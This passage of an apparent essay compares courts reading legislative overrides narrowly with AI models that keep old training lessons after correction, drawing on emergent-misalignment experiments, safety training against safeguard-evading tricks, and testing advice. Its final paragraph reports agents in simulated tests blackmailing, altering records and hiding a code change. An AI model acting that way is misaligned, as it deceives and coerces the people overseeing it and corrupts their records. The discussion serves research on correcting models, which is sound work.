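Kaplan cited *Gilbert* in his opinion, so an appeals court could see which rule he had applied and correct him. A model's answer contains no such citation. A model can write out its reasoning, but Kolt and colleagues point out that current methods of explaining AI systems often miss the real reasons for their answers.

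Researchers therefore need a comparison to show that an old lesson caused a new failure. Without one, they can't tell whether a corrected model's mistake is left over from the old lesson, a side effect of the correction or an unrelated error. Dubiński and colleagues made such a comparison and found that GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the coding instruction before they trained it on insecure code, but gave a few after they trained it on that code and then corrected it.

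Courts keep citing overridden decisions in large part because legal research services fail to warn that the decisions were overridden. This problem has no clear counterpart in a trained model. Training corrects a model by changing its weights, so the model has no corrections to look up before it answers. To the extent that courts cite these decisions because they do not know about the override, the citation counts are not evidence about models.

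The more relevant cases are those in which judges discussed an override and still read it narrowly, as Rehnquist did in *Newport News*, Alito in *Ledbetter* and Easterbrook in *CBOCS*. But political disagreement is also most likely to have played a part in these cases. Few legal examples therefore involve neither ignorance of the override nor politics, which limits how much we can learn about AI from the courts.

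### Testing, retraining and deliberate exceptions

Congress cannot try out an override before passing it. Federal courts decide only actual disputes, so members learn how judges will read the new text after someone sues, often years later. A developer, by contrast, can test a corrected model on thousands of questions before releasing it. If the correction fails, the developer can return to an earlier version and train it differently.

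He and colleagues apply a similar idea to written principles. In their method, a model interprets each draft in 12 ways, and another step rewrites the draft to reduce disagreement between the interpretations. Legislative drafters could try this on a bill, although agreement among a model's interpretations would not guarantee agreement among judges.

Retraining has costs, and a developer may find a problem too late to retrain the model conveniently. OpenAI used an instruction to deal with GPT-5.5's goblins because it discovered the cause after training had begun.

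Sometimes the old rule should survive, as when Congress wants only to add an exception to it. Developers also want some corrections to be narrow. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train a model directly against a specific trick for getting around its safeguards. An edit to one fact should leave unrelated facts unchanged, and the tests in *SUIT* also measure whether it does.

Developers usually know whether they wanted a narrow correction or a broad one, whereas a judge has to infer what hundreds of legislators wanted, and they may never have agreed. The persistence of old reasoning is therefore easier to call a failure in a model than in a court.

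### Practical lessons for correcting models

The remaining lessons are modest and rest more on the AI experiments than on the comparison with courts. Developers should test a correction on cases near the original error as well as on ordinary ones. Betley's group trained models on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and found no broader misbehavior. When Dubiński and colleagues retested this training with questions that mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, an average of 7.1 percent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, although GPT-4o was hardly affected.

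An average can also fail to show where a problem remains. After the full correction for insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers under the coding instruction, concentrated in two of the eight questions.

Developers should also vary the settings in which they correct a model. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to safety training that had consisted of ordinary chats. The tools were of no use for the users' requests, but adding the descriptions substantially reduced misbehavior in tests where the model acted on its own.

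A correction should also address the reason for a behavior. In the experiment with ethical advice, Claude rewrote each example answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time instead of about 1 percent. Reasons work best with examples. In the cheese experiment, Anthropic found that models trained only on the explanation applied it less well to new subjects than models that also saw the chats. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model may memorize a statement of principles without acting on it.

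The law offers some support for correcting reasoning. Citations to *Sutton* and *Toyota* fell sharply after Congress named both cases and rejected their reasoning, although the publicity around the 2008 Act probably contributed to the drop.

A model's good behavior on the corrected case also does not prove that the wider problem is gone. Kaplan could have ruled for a pregnant employee under the 1978 Act and still dismissed Martinez's claims. After AI developers had made progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding a code change. These failures may be unrelated to the cause of the blackmail, but the blackmail tests alone would not have revealed them.
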